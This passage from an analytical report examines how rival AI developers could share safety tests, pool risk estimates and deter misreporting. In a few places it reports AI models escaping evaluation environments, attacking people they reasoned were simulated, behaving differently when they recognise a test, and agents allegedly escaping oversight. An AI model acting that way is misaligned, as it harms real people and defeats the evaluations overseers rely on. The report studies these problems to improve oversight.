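where dᵢ is its own error. The own error is now half as large, and the test's error has become a shared error. The chance that a given developer wrongly acts falls from 16% to 8%, and the chance that at least one of the five does so falls from 58% to 24%. If the test's error is only half as large as a developer's, the developers should give the test four-fifths of the weight, and the chance that anyone acts falls to about 3.5%.

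The benefit is smaller if the developers already vote. A majority vote without the test allows the bad action about 3% of the time, and adding the less accurate test raises this to about 4%. Each developer has good reason to trust the test as much as its own judgment, but when all five do so, an error in the test affects every vote and their independent opinions count for less. They would do better to vote on their own estimates and count the test as a sixth opinion, or to give the test less weight than each would if deciding alone.

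The greatest danger is a badly wrong test, because no voting rule can recover information that the test has removed from every developer's estimate. Suppose the test gives a value of +1 for an action whose true value is −1. Each of the five developers then has an even chance of approving the action. At least one approves in 97% of cases, and a majority approves in half.

All four break-ins that Anthropic found happened in evaluations built by the same outside partner, with the same misconfiguration. The partner told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it was connected. If one firm supplies tests to several developers, a single mistake can spoil the evidence for all of them. The obvious protection is to use two or three testers who build their tests separately, although this costs more and takes longer.

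### Models that notice the test

A test is misleading if the model behaves differently because it recognises the situation. After the July incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the exercise as a simulation and reran it. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models.

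Awareness of a test can therefore make a model look worse as well as better. A model may attack more freely than it would in ordinary use if it believes no real people are involved, or hold back if it believes it is being examined. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better in the same exercise, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the test explains the change. A voter deciding on the release of a newer model would need to know which explanation is correct.

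Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That is sensible, but there is no equally simple rule for good behaviour. Souly, Kirk and colleagues' earlier *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) looked for signs that four models would sabotage safety research and confirmed none, though the models often refused requests. Such a result is reassuring only to the extent that the models did not recognise the test, or that recognising it did not change their behaviour. It is also less informative if a developer keeps adjusting a model until it passes, because the model may have learned to pass the test without becoming safe in other situations.

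### Abilities the testers fail to draw out

Testers can also underestimate what a model can do if they give it poor tools, too few attempts or unsuitable tasks. For example, two outside assessments of GPT-6 Astra reached different results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could exploit serious weaknesses in a range of systems but could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". AISI then watched the same model break into AISI's own hardened network in every completed run. The targets and set-ups differed, so both findings may be correct. But a committee that had read only the first assessment would have thought the model much less capable.

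A result also applies only to the version tested. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer one in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The difference could be chance with so few attempts, but the newer version also completed an industrial control range that no earlier model had passed, which makes a real improvement more likely. If a developer keeps training a model after the test, the testers need to repeat at least part of the test.

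### Too little time

Developers want test results quickly because delay costs them money, and testers often need more time than they get. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to test an upcoming model. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that they had six months to test it, and that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. In 2026, METR needed more than 11 weeks to answer one broad question about Anthropic.

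Automated tests are much faster. A run on Zero Energy can finish in an afternoon, and testers can conduct many at once. Working out what else to test, building the exercise and interpreting strange results take longer. The institute's investigation of the July incident took almost three months. A deadline of a few weeks is therefore reasonable for a fixed set of tests on a familiar danger, but too short for testing a new danger.

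### Secret results

To make a joint decision, rivals need to see each other's test results, but testers gain access to models by promising confidentiality. METR (2026) restricts information about unreleased models, including their abilities and the developer's identity, to the researchers directly involved, who use codenames. This protects the developer from leaks, but it also keeps a warning about one company's model from reaching the four companies about to build something similar.

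Embedded evaluators face the same problem. Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can redact non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. That concern is legitimate, since publishing such evidence could worsen the race, but readers must take METR's word for much of the argument.

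What a company leaves out can matter to a decision. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version of the same report, which METR read, put the central estimate just below two and added that the speedup might plausibly exceed two. Both versions are defensible, but a voter who read only the public one would have thought the threshold was further away than Anthropic did.

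### No power to stop a release

An accurate, public evaluation may still not affect any decision. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models in July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could publish its disagreement about the threshold but could not make any decision depend on it.

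OpenAI says that it evaluates a model's alignment before using it internally, and that the evaluation can block that use. But OpenAI also runs the test, judges the result and bears any losses from delay. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes giving governments legal authority, beyond what current law provides, to block dangerous deployments. Without such authority, a shared test can stop a release only if the developers have agreed beforehand to be bound by it.

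### What a test must deliver

For a joint decision, the testers first need to specify the harm. "Dangerous at hacking" is too vague to vote on, because five developers could agree with it and mean different things. OpenAI's definition of its "Critical" cyber level is more useful. Under that definition, a model can reach the level by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human help. Even this depends heavily on what counts as well defended, as the disagreement between Irregular's findings and AISI's shows. The testers should list the target systems, or at least the defences those systems must have, before anyone runs the model.

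They should also agree in advance on the score that triggers a vote, the number of attempts, the tools and the exact version of the model. Otherwise a developer that dislikes a result can argue that the test was unfair, and a rival can argue that a harmless result was alarming. When OpenAI first assessed GPT-6 Astra, it concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level. A joint procedure has to settle beforehand whether such a finding counts as a pass, and for an irreversible action it probably should not.

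Testers must report the uncertainty with the score. A model that fails all 12 attempts at a task could still have a success rate of up to 22%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes 59 failures in a row. But more attempts reduce only the uncertainty due to chance, and even 59 failures are weak evidence if the model was holding back or lacked a tool that real attackers have. Testers should therefore state separately how likely they think it is that the test underestimated the model.

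Everyone who votes must receive the results at the same time and in the same form. Attack methods and training secrets can stay private, but voters need to know which harm was tested for, the threshold, the score, the testers' doubts, and whether anything withheld would change the conclusion. METR already secures the right to disclose whether its findings depend significantly on redacted material, and a shared tester could require the same right before accepting work.

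## Combining rival developers' risk estimates

Five developers can read the same test report and still give different estimates of the risk of taking an action. Before combining their estimates, they have to make sure all five are answering the same question. They also need a formula for combining them, and the choice of formula can determine whether the action goes ahead.

### Agreeing on the question

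A risk estimate is a stated probability that a named action leads to a named harm within a named period. The estimate depends heavily on which harm is named. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a mid-2026 survey in which the median expert gave a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. For an AI catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity, the median estimate for 2050 was 5% if AI progressed rapidly and 1% if it progressed slowly. Extending the period to 2100 doubled both estimates.

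Different definitions also make it hard to compare different groups' estimates. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. They counted a harm as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, the experts' average probability of such a harm by 2030 was 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold nearer 800 million deaths produced figures between 0.01% and 0.35% for the same year. The definition can't explain the whole gap, because the tournaments also had different participants, but averaging the two sets of answers would still be meaningless.

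Developers must also agree on what each estimate assumes about the others. Suppose everyone believes that publishing a model's weights carries a 4% risk of a serious attack, and that a rival's release would create a 3% risk of the same attack anyway. One developer reports 4%, while another reports 1%, the risk that its own release would add. They agree about the facts, but pooling their estimates would register a disagreement. Reporting only the added risk is dangerous if everyone does it, because each developer can then justify its own release by assuming that the others will go ahead. If the procedure binds all five, the estimate should assume that the other four hold back, because a refusal would bind them too.

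A usable question might therefore be: if this developer publishes this model's weights in March, and nobody else publishes a comparable model, how likely is it that someone will use the weights within two years in an attack that does more than $10 billion of damage?

### Three formulas, two verdicts

Suppose the five answers are 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 20%, and the developers have agreed to refuse any action whose pooled risk is above 3%. The arithmetic mean is the sum of the estimates divided by their number:

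(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n = 28.5% / 5 = 5.7%

The median is the middle estimate, 2%. The geometric mean of odds takes more steps. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so a probability p corresponds to odds of o = p / (1 − p), and 20% becomes 0.25. The developers multiply the five odds together, take the fifth root and convert the result back into a probability:

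O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n) = 0.0267

p = O / (1 + O) = 2.6%

The arithmetic mean blocks the action, while the other two methods allow it. A change in one developer's estimate also affects the methods' results differently.

| Estimates | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% | 5.7% | 2% | 2.6% |
| Highest raised from 20% to 40% | 9.7% | 2% | 3.1% |
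| Lowest cut from 0.5% to 0.01% | 5.6% | 2% | 1.2% |

The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the highest estimate. If the other four estimates stay the same, the most worried developer can block the action alone by reporting anything above 6.5%. The geometric mean is very sensitive to tiny numbers, and a single report of exactly zero makes the pooled risk zero regardless of the others, so anyone who uses it needs to set a minimum estimate above zero. Each formula therefore gives some developer a reason to misreport, and a procedure has to address that separately.

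### Choosing between them

In theory, the group should treat each developer's estimate as evidence and update on it using the rules of probability. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) points out that this is hard to apply and, in the general case, computationally intractable. The alternative is to list the properties that a good formula for combining estimates should have and see which formulas have them.

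Two reasonable properties of a pooling method conflict. One is that developers should get the same result whether they pool their estimates before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose the five developers above receive a new test result that triples the odds of harm. With the geometric mean, the pooled risk becomes 7.4% in either order. With the arithmetic mean, it is 15.4% if they pool first and 13.3% if they update first, so whoever sets the timetable has some influence over the result.

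The other property is that the risks of separate harms should add up. Suppose one developer estimates a 1% risk of a cyber disaster and a 9% risk of a biological one, a second estimates the reverse, and both treat the two disasters as mutually exclusive. Each thinks the total risk is 10%. The arithmetic mean gives 5% for each harm, which adds up to 10%. The geometric mean gives about 3% for each, or 6% in total, so splitting a harm into categories makes the action look safer. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that no formula can have both properties. It also cites statisticians who doubt that this matters much, because a group's pooled opinion needn't behave like one person's beliefs.

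According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), the geometric mean is typically more accurate than the arithmetic mean on real forecasts, perhaps because it gives more weight to low probabilities. The main evidence is a 2014 study by Satopää and colleagues, which used about 1,300 forecasters and 69 questions on geopolitics. *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* recommends the geometric mean as the default on similar grounds. But a method that works well on elections and treaties could do badly on rare disasters, where experts may give a very low probability because they have failed to imagine how the disaster could happen.

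For irreversible actions, the arithmetic mean is probably the better choice. Suppose the developers agree on the action's benefit, B, and the size of the possible harm, H. A developer who estimates the probability of harm as p values the action at B − pH, so averaging the developers' values is equivalent to using the arithmetic mean of their probabilities. The action is worth taking only if p is below B / H, so a benefit of 3 and a harm of 100 give the 3% limit in the example. The arithmetic mean also prevents a developer who is very confident that the action is safe from cancelling another's serious warning. Reasonable people disagree about which mean to use, which is a good reason to write the formula into the agreement before anyone has seen an estimate.

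### How much averaging helps

Bostrom and colleagues note that in the model of the unilateralist's curse, the best joint estimate is the average of the individual estimates. If the five developers' errors are independent and each has variance 1, the average error has a variance of 1/5 and a standard deviation of 0.447. In the earlier example of an action worth −1, the group wrongly approves the action only if the average error is above +1, or 2.24 standard deviations. That happens 1.3% of the time, compared with 58% when any developer can act alone.

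Now suppose that the errors of any two developers have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average of n estimates is

ρ + (1 − ρ) / n

With five developers and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the average error is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, and the standard deviation is 0.775. An average error of +1 is only 1.29 standard deviations out, so the group wrongly approves the action 9.8% of the time. In the earlier calculation for this case, where half the variance is shared, the chance that at least one developer acts alone was 41%. Averaging is still a large improvement, but it reduces only the developers' individual errors, not the error they share.

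Adding more developers of the same kind would barely help, since even an unlimited number would wrongly approve the action 7.9% of the time. One outside assessor whose errors are independent of the developers' would help more, even if no more accurate than they are. If the group gave that assessor three-eighths of the weight, the rate of wrongful approval would fall to about 5%. A specialist in the harm, such as someone who defends hospital networks, may be a better choice than another AI researcher.

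These percentages illustrate the effect and aren't forecasts. An estimate as small as 1% can be too high by at most one percentage point, but it can be too low by far more.

### Evidence that everyone has already counted

Whether an average is the right summary depends on where the estimates come from. Suppose five developers each start with a risk estimate of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, and all read the same public test result, which quadruples those odds. Each now estimates the risk at 3.9%. The average is also 3.9%, which is correct because they all relied on the same piece of evidence.

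Suppose instead that each developer ran its own test, that the tests were independent given the truth, and that each result multiplied the odds by four. Each developer again estimates 3.9%, but the five results together multiply the odds by 4^5, or 1,024, so the correct combined estimate is 91%. How the group should combine identical estimates therefore depends on whether the evidence behind them is shared. Averaging would badly understate the danger in this case, while multiplying would count a shared warning five times.

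Forecasters often try to correct for separate evidence by moving the pooled estimate away from 50%, and Satopää and colleagues found that this improved accuracy. Here it would be dangerous, because moving an estimate of 2.6% away from 50% makes it smaller, even if all the developers' private evidence pointed towards danger. The correction should instead move the estimate away from the one everyone started with. Each developer should therefore report that starting estimate, the evidence it used, and which of that evidence it believes the others also have.

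### Weighting by track record

Equal weights are hard to defend if some developers are much better judges than others. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, developed a way to measure how well experts judge. Each expert answers test questions whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn, giving a range as well as a best guess. Experts earn more weight if their ranges are narrow and contain the truth as often as their stated confidence implies. Those who score below a cut-off get no weight.

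Colson and Cooke tested performance weighting in 2017 on 33 earlier studies, setting the weights with most of the test questions and scoring the result on the rest. It beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33, mostly because it gave narrower ranges. Equal weighting did somewhat better at producing ranges that contained the true value, which matters more than narrowness when the purpose is to avoid a disaster.

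The method has a more basic problem with AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) observes that experts have no track record of predicting artificial general intelligence. They have none for the catastrophes in question either. Developers could build a record on nearer-term questions, such as how their next model will score on a rival's test or how long a new cyber range will stay difficult for models, but it is unclear whether skill at those predictions carries over to predicting rare harms. Until developers have a record on perhaps a few dozen questions, equal weights are safer, partly because rivals would argue at length over any others.

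### Discussion before averaging

Developers might also reduce their errors by hearing one another's reasons. In a Delphi study, experts give estimates anonymously, see a summary of everyone's numbers and arguments, and then revise. Rowe and Wright found in a 1999 review that Delphi groups were more accurate than a plain average of separate opinions in 12 studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. Many of those studies used students and general-knowledge questions. In a newer version, the IDEA protocol, people estimate privately, discuss openly and estimate privately again, and the organisers then average the results.

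The private first estimate matters because discussion can spread one developer's mistake to the others. It also records how far apart the developers' estimates were before they heard from each other.

Discussion doesn't reliably produce agreement. Saeri and colleagues ran three Delphi rounds in the autumn of 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them. The experts mostly agreed on who was responsible for a risk but still differed sharply on the probability of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues write that the method "exposes rather than resolves" this kind of disagreement. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Hadshar describes, 80 superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records on short-term questions) and 89 experts deliberated in four stages. In a follow-up the next year, 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics worked on the question for eight weeks.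 After that, the worried group still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

### Pooling numbers without showing them

A developer may not want its rivals to see its estimate, since a high number could give them clues about what an unreleased model can do. The simplest solution is for all five to send their estimates to an outsider they trust, who announces only the result. METR's assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI worked somewhat like this, although METR gave its conclusions in words and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies.

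In that pilot, a company could leave without public notice at any point before it approved the use of its private information. The same rule would be a serious flaw in a pool. If the developer with the 20% estimate withdrew from the example above, the mean of the remaining four would be 2.1%, and the action would go ahead. The outsider should therefore fix the list of participants in advance and announce no result if anyone leaves.

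Developers who trust nobody can use secure multi-party computation, a set of cryptographic methods for calculating a result while keeping the inputs secret. In a basic version, each of the five developers splits its estimate into five numbers, keeps one and sends one to each rival. The developer with an estimate of 20% might pick four random numbers, such as 412, −87, −305 and 61, and then add a fifth, −61, to bring the total to 20. Each developer then adds up the five numbers it holds, one from each estimate, and announces the sum. The five sums add up to 28.5, and dividing by five gives the mean of 5.7%. Real systems choose the numbers so that nobody can learn anything about an estimate from a single piece of it. The same procedure works for the geometric mean if the developers split the logarithms of their odds.

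Companies already pool confidential data about their losses from cyberattacks on a system of this kind, SCRAM, which researchers at MIT built. MIT News explains that the data stay encrypted during the calculation, and that each firm must then use its own secret key to help unlock the answer. Magrefty's *Advancing SCRAM* adds that even a firm's participation can stay confidential, though a pool of frontier developers would not want that feature.

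With only five contributors, the pooled result reveals information about the individual estimates. The developer that reported 0.5% can work out that the other four estimates add up to 28%, so at least one rival reported 7% or more. Four developers who shared their estimates with each other could calculate the fifth's exactly. SCRAM's designers faced the same problem. Pence, in *Beyond Cryptography*, looked for a way to protect firms when there are few of them and they can't accept much random noise in the result. The developers could limit the leak by computing only whether the pooled risk is above 3%, but then they wouldn't know how close the decision was.

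Keeping firms' numbers secret may not be enough to persuade them to join. Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most* reports that many of the firms approached about SCRAM were interested but wanted to see the first results before they contributed. Secrecy also hides the reasoning behind the numbers. METR found that much of the evidence Anthropic withheld from its published assessment had several plausible interpretations. If developers pooled only their numbers, the others could not question the interpretation a company had chosen.

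### What developers share today

No frontier developer is publicly known to pool numerical risk estimates with its rivals. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* lists what its member firms exchange under a voluntary agreement. The list covers flaws in their models, attempts to attack or manipulate them, and information about dangerous capabilities, but not probabilities of harm. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) says such exchanges aim to pool knowledge about specific risks, and that companies need clearer legal protection to do this.

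Public estimates are mostly expressed in words rather than numbers, and cover one company at a time. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which METR (2026) reviewed, called the catastrophic risk from automated research "very low". For the July models, the company and METR both called it "low". Nobody can average "low" with "very low", or compare either with a 3% limit.

Expert surveys suggest that rival developers' numerical risk estimates would differ widely. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). If a risk limit were set between those figures, the choice between median and mean would determine whether the combined estimate exceeded it. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues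 (2025) found that about half of the total variation in experts' AI forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

Some of this spread comes from vague questions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists well-known individuals' estimates of AI catastrophe that run from about 10% to 99.9%, and notes that many of the estimates give no time period and that they define the catastrophe differently. Five developers estimating the risk of one named release from the same test results would probably differ less. They could check this by making private estimates for a few models whose weights are already public, where no decision depends on the answer.

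## Keeping developers from misreporting risk

Developers who pool their risk estimates have commercial reasons to misreport them. A developer that wants to release a model gains by understating its risk, while rivals have a reason to overstate it because they gain if the release is delayed or cancelled. The bias need not be deliberate, since people who have spent a year building a model may sincerely find reasons to trust it.

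In the earlier example, the estimates were 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 20%, and the limit was 3%. Suppose the developer that wants to publish the model gave the 20% estimate because its own unreleased tests alarmed it. If the group uses the arithmetic mean, that honest estimate brings the result to 5.7%, and the group blocks the release. If the developer reports 5% instead, the mean falls to 2.7% and the release goes ahead.

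Now suppose the group uses the median, and the 0.5% comes from a rival that wants to keep the model off the market. If the rival reports 100% instead, the median rises from 2% to 5% and the group blocks the release. A report of 3.1% would also block it, and nobody could tell that report from an honest opinion.

Using the median reduces the damage a false report can do. In this example, no single report can move the median outside the range from 1% to 5%, whereas the rival's report of 100% would raise the mean by almost 20 percentage points. But when the median is close to the risk limit, a small shift is enough to change the decision.

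Developers may also be lenient with one another. Each expects to bring its own release to the group soon, so all five might understate every risk in return for the same treatment. No estimate would then stand out as suspicious.

### Why unsupported claims carry little information

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied cheap talk, which is communication that is free to send and that nobody can check. They showed that when a better-informed party wants a somewhat different decision than the listener does, it ends up revealing only which of several ranges the truth lies in, however precise its own knowledge is.

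Suppose a model's danger is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. A committee wants restrictions that match the danger exactly, and the developer wants them 0.1 lower. If the committee believed every report, the developer would subtract 0.1. The committee would learn to add it back, and the developer would then subtract more. The developer can credibly convey only whether the danger is below or above 0.7. The committee responds with restrictions of 0.35 or 0.85, the middle of each range. A developer whose model is at exactly 0.7 wants 0.6, which is equally far from both, so developers on either side of 0.7 do best by reporting truthfully.

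If the developer wanted restrictions only 0.02 lower, it could credibly distinguish five ranges. If it wanted them 0.25 lower or more, its reports would convey nothing. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on cheap talk explain that, at the extremes, full honesty is possible when both sides want the same thing, and talk is uninformative when one side's gain is the other's loss.

A yes-or-no decision on a release works in much the same way. Suppose the risks of candidate models are spread evenly between 0% and 20%, only the developer knows its model's risk, and the committee approves if the expected risk is below 3%. A developer willing to run a 5% risk will call its model safe whenever the risk is below 5%. Models it calls safe have an average risk of 2.5%, so the committee can approve them. A developer willing to run a 10% risk will call its model safe whenever the risk is below 10%. The average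 risk is then 5%, so the committee has to refuse every model, including the 15% of candidates whose risk is below 3%. A developer with one of those models therefore has its own reason to want someone to check its claims.

Statements against the speaker's interest are more believable, so a group should take it seriously when a developer calls its own model dangerous or a rival calls that model safe.

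Cai and Wang found in a 2006 experiment that students playing this kind of game revealed more of the truth than the theory predicts. Companies have far more at stake, so relying on them to do the same would be unwise.

### When the median rewards the truth

The median's reputation for being hard to manipulate comes largely from *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (Moulin, 1980). Moulin considered people who each have a favourite point on a scale and like other points less the further they are from it in either direction. If each person names only their favourite and the group adopts the median, nobody can gain by lying. Suppose five colleagues are setting a thermostat, the median request is 21 degrees, and one of them wants 18. If that colleague asks for 10 instead, the median stays at 21, and asking for more than 21 can only make the room warmer.

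Moulin also showed that the group can add fixed ballots in advance without losing this protection. With five people, three fixed ballots at the top of the scale and one at the bottom make the second-highest request the winner. A cautious group of developers could therefore use the second-highest estimate, which is 5% in the example.

The median protects against misreporting only if each developer wants the announced figure to be as close as possible to what it believes. The rival that believes the risk is 0.5% wants the announced figure to be above 3% because that would block the release, so it has a reason to report a higher number than it believes. The median therefore reflects the figures participants want, which match their beliefs only if they have no stake in the result.

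Comparing the median with a limit is the same as taking a majority vote. The group blocks the release if at least three of the five estimates are above 3%. Only two would have been above 3% if everyone had reported honestly, but the rival lied and made it three. The median is therefore a sensible rule for a panel of outsiders who care only about getting the figure right, but it doesn't stop competitors from lying.

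### Paying for accuracy

A scoring rule pays forecasters according to how close their estimates come to what happens. The best known is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. A forecaster who reports probability p pays a penalty of (p − x)², where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the forecaster really believes the probability is q, the expected penalty is

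q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The forecaster can't change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only if p equals q. Honest reporting therefore gives the lowest average penalty, and a lie adds (p − q)² to it.

Unfortunately, that cost is small. A developer that believes the risk is 20% but reports 5% raises its expected penalty by 0.15², or 2.25%, of the largest possible penalty. If the largest penalty is $1 million, the lie costs $22,500. If the release is worth $100 million to the developer, the largest penalty would have to be about $4.4 billion before the lie cost more than the release is worth.

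The rarity of catastrophes adds to the problem, because a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a risk estimate was accurate. The chance of two years without an attack is 99% if the risk over that period is 1%, and still 95% if the risk is 5%. Ruling out a 5% risk with 95% confidence would take 59 comparable releases in a row without an attack. If a catastrophe does happen, the company that owes the penalty may be bankrupt.

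A blocked action never produces an outcome to score, so the rival that reports a 100% risk and gets the release blocked can't be proved wrong and pays nothing. In *Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (2011), Chen, Kash and colleagues solve this by giving every option at least a small probability of going ahead and scaling up the payments when an unlikely one does. If refused releases went ahead one time in 100, with payments 100 times larger, forecasters would again do best by reporting honestly. But this would mean sometimes publishing dangerous weights at random, which nobody should do to keep forecasters honest.

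Scoring predictions is more promising for questions whose answers will become known whatever the group decides. Before a shared test, each developer could predict how often the model will complete a particular network attack. After the test, the group can see which developers consistently underrate their own models or overrate their rivals'. This measures developers' honesty about what a model can do better than their honesty about whether someone will misuse it.

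### Paying for agreement

Other methods are designed to reward honesty without waiting for an outcome. In peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, the organiser pays each participant according to how well its report predicts another participant's.

Suppose a model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and each developer has a private test that raises an alarm for 80% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones. A developer whose test raised an alarm should expect a 68% chance that a given rival's test did too, while a developer whose test didn't should expect a 32% chance. The organiser turns each report into the matching forecast and scores that forecast against the rival's report using the Brier penalty. If the rival is honest, a developer's average penalty is 0.22 for telling the truth and 0.35 for lying.

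But if all five developers agree to report no alarm whatever they find, each loses only 0.10. The method therefore rewards the collusion that companies with their own releases would find most tempting. Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed a fix in 2013, which rewards agreement about the same item only to the extent that it exceeds agreement across different items. That works for tasks such as labelling thousands of images, but frontier developers make only a handful of comparable decisions a year. No version can reward a developer for revealing a danger that only it knows about, because no rival's report would confirm it.

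In the Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec published in 2004, each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. People score higher for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. The method relies on people treating their own view as evidence about what others think, so that someone who holds a view expects others to underestimate how common it is.

There is some evidence that the truth serum works. In 2012, John, Loewenstein and Prelec surveyed more than 2,000 psychologists about dubious research practices, and told some of them that donations to charity would depend on their truth-serum scores. In that group 1.7% admitted falsifying data, compared with 0.6% in the other. The original method needs many respondents, but Witkowski and Parkes devised a version in 2012 that works with as few as three for yes-or-no questions, so a small group could use it.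 The more serious problem is that the truth serum and peer prediction both assume that participants care only about the reward on offer. A developer may have a $100 million release depending on its answers, which the psychologists did not.

### Evidence that others can check

A simpler approach is to ask developers for less opinion and more evidence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a range with cheap talk at one end and, at the other, models in which people can withhold information but can't falsify it. A raw test log that the testers have signed is much closer to the second end than a risk estimate given as a percentage.

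Withholding evidence is less of a problem when everyone knows that the evidence exists. The developer with the best results will publish them. The developer with the next best then has to publish too, or the others will assume the worst, and the same pressure applies to each remaining developer in turn. Grossman and Milgrom each described this process in 1981. It fails when outsiders can't tell whether there is anything to disclose. A developer that runs 20 versions of a test and shows its rivals only the mildest result can mislead them without stating anything false. The group should therefore require developers to register each test before running it, as medical journals do with clinical trials, and should count a missing result as a bad one.

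The same demand should apply to warnings. A rival that claims a 100% risk can reproduce an attack or point out a flaw in the test. If it can do neither, its estimate deserves no more weight than that of anyone else who has read the same report.

Auditors can confirm that a test took place and that the summary matches the logs. They can't confirm that a risk estimate of 5% is right, but they can compare it with what the company told its own directors or insurers. A developer that told its board 20% and its rivals 5% would have to explain the difference. An embedded evaluator is well placed to notice such a gap.

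The penalty needed to deter a lie depends on the chance of getting caught. If a lie is worth $100 million to a developer and auditors catch one in ten, the penalty must exceed $1 billion.

### What state law forbids

Actual penalties are far lower. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) bars a frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its frontier models. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the California Legislature's analysis, late changes cut this maximum from $10 million and exempted statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

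New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same ban. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the amendment cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first offence and from $30 million to $3 million for any later one. The table compares California's law with the amended text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

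| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| False statements about catastrophic risk | Banned, with a good-faith exception | Banned, with a good-faith exception |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
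| Confidential summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Every three months, or on a schedule agreed with the state |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No |

Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Neither ban is limited to public statements, so both would seem to apply to an estimate that a developer gives its rivals. But they cover only what a developer says about its own frontier models, so a developer that deliberately overstates the danger of a competitor's model breaks neither. The bans also don't cover models trained with 10^26 operations or fewer.

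Another gap is that the definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but apparently not one that a human hacker directs throughout. If a group asked its members about both kinds of attack, the law would cover only their answers about the first kind. Even where the law applies, the good-faith exception makes it hard to punish a company for giving a mistaken probability unless documents show that it believed something else.

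The first large case of this kind in California relies on older law. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack, citing the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran such tests under constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. No court has ruled on the allegations. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major lab has found.

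Congress could also override the state duties. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described one such proposal in June. As of mid-November, Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI bill.

### Employees who know the real number

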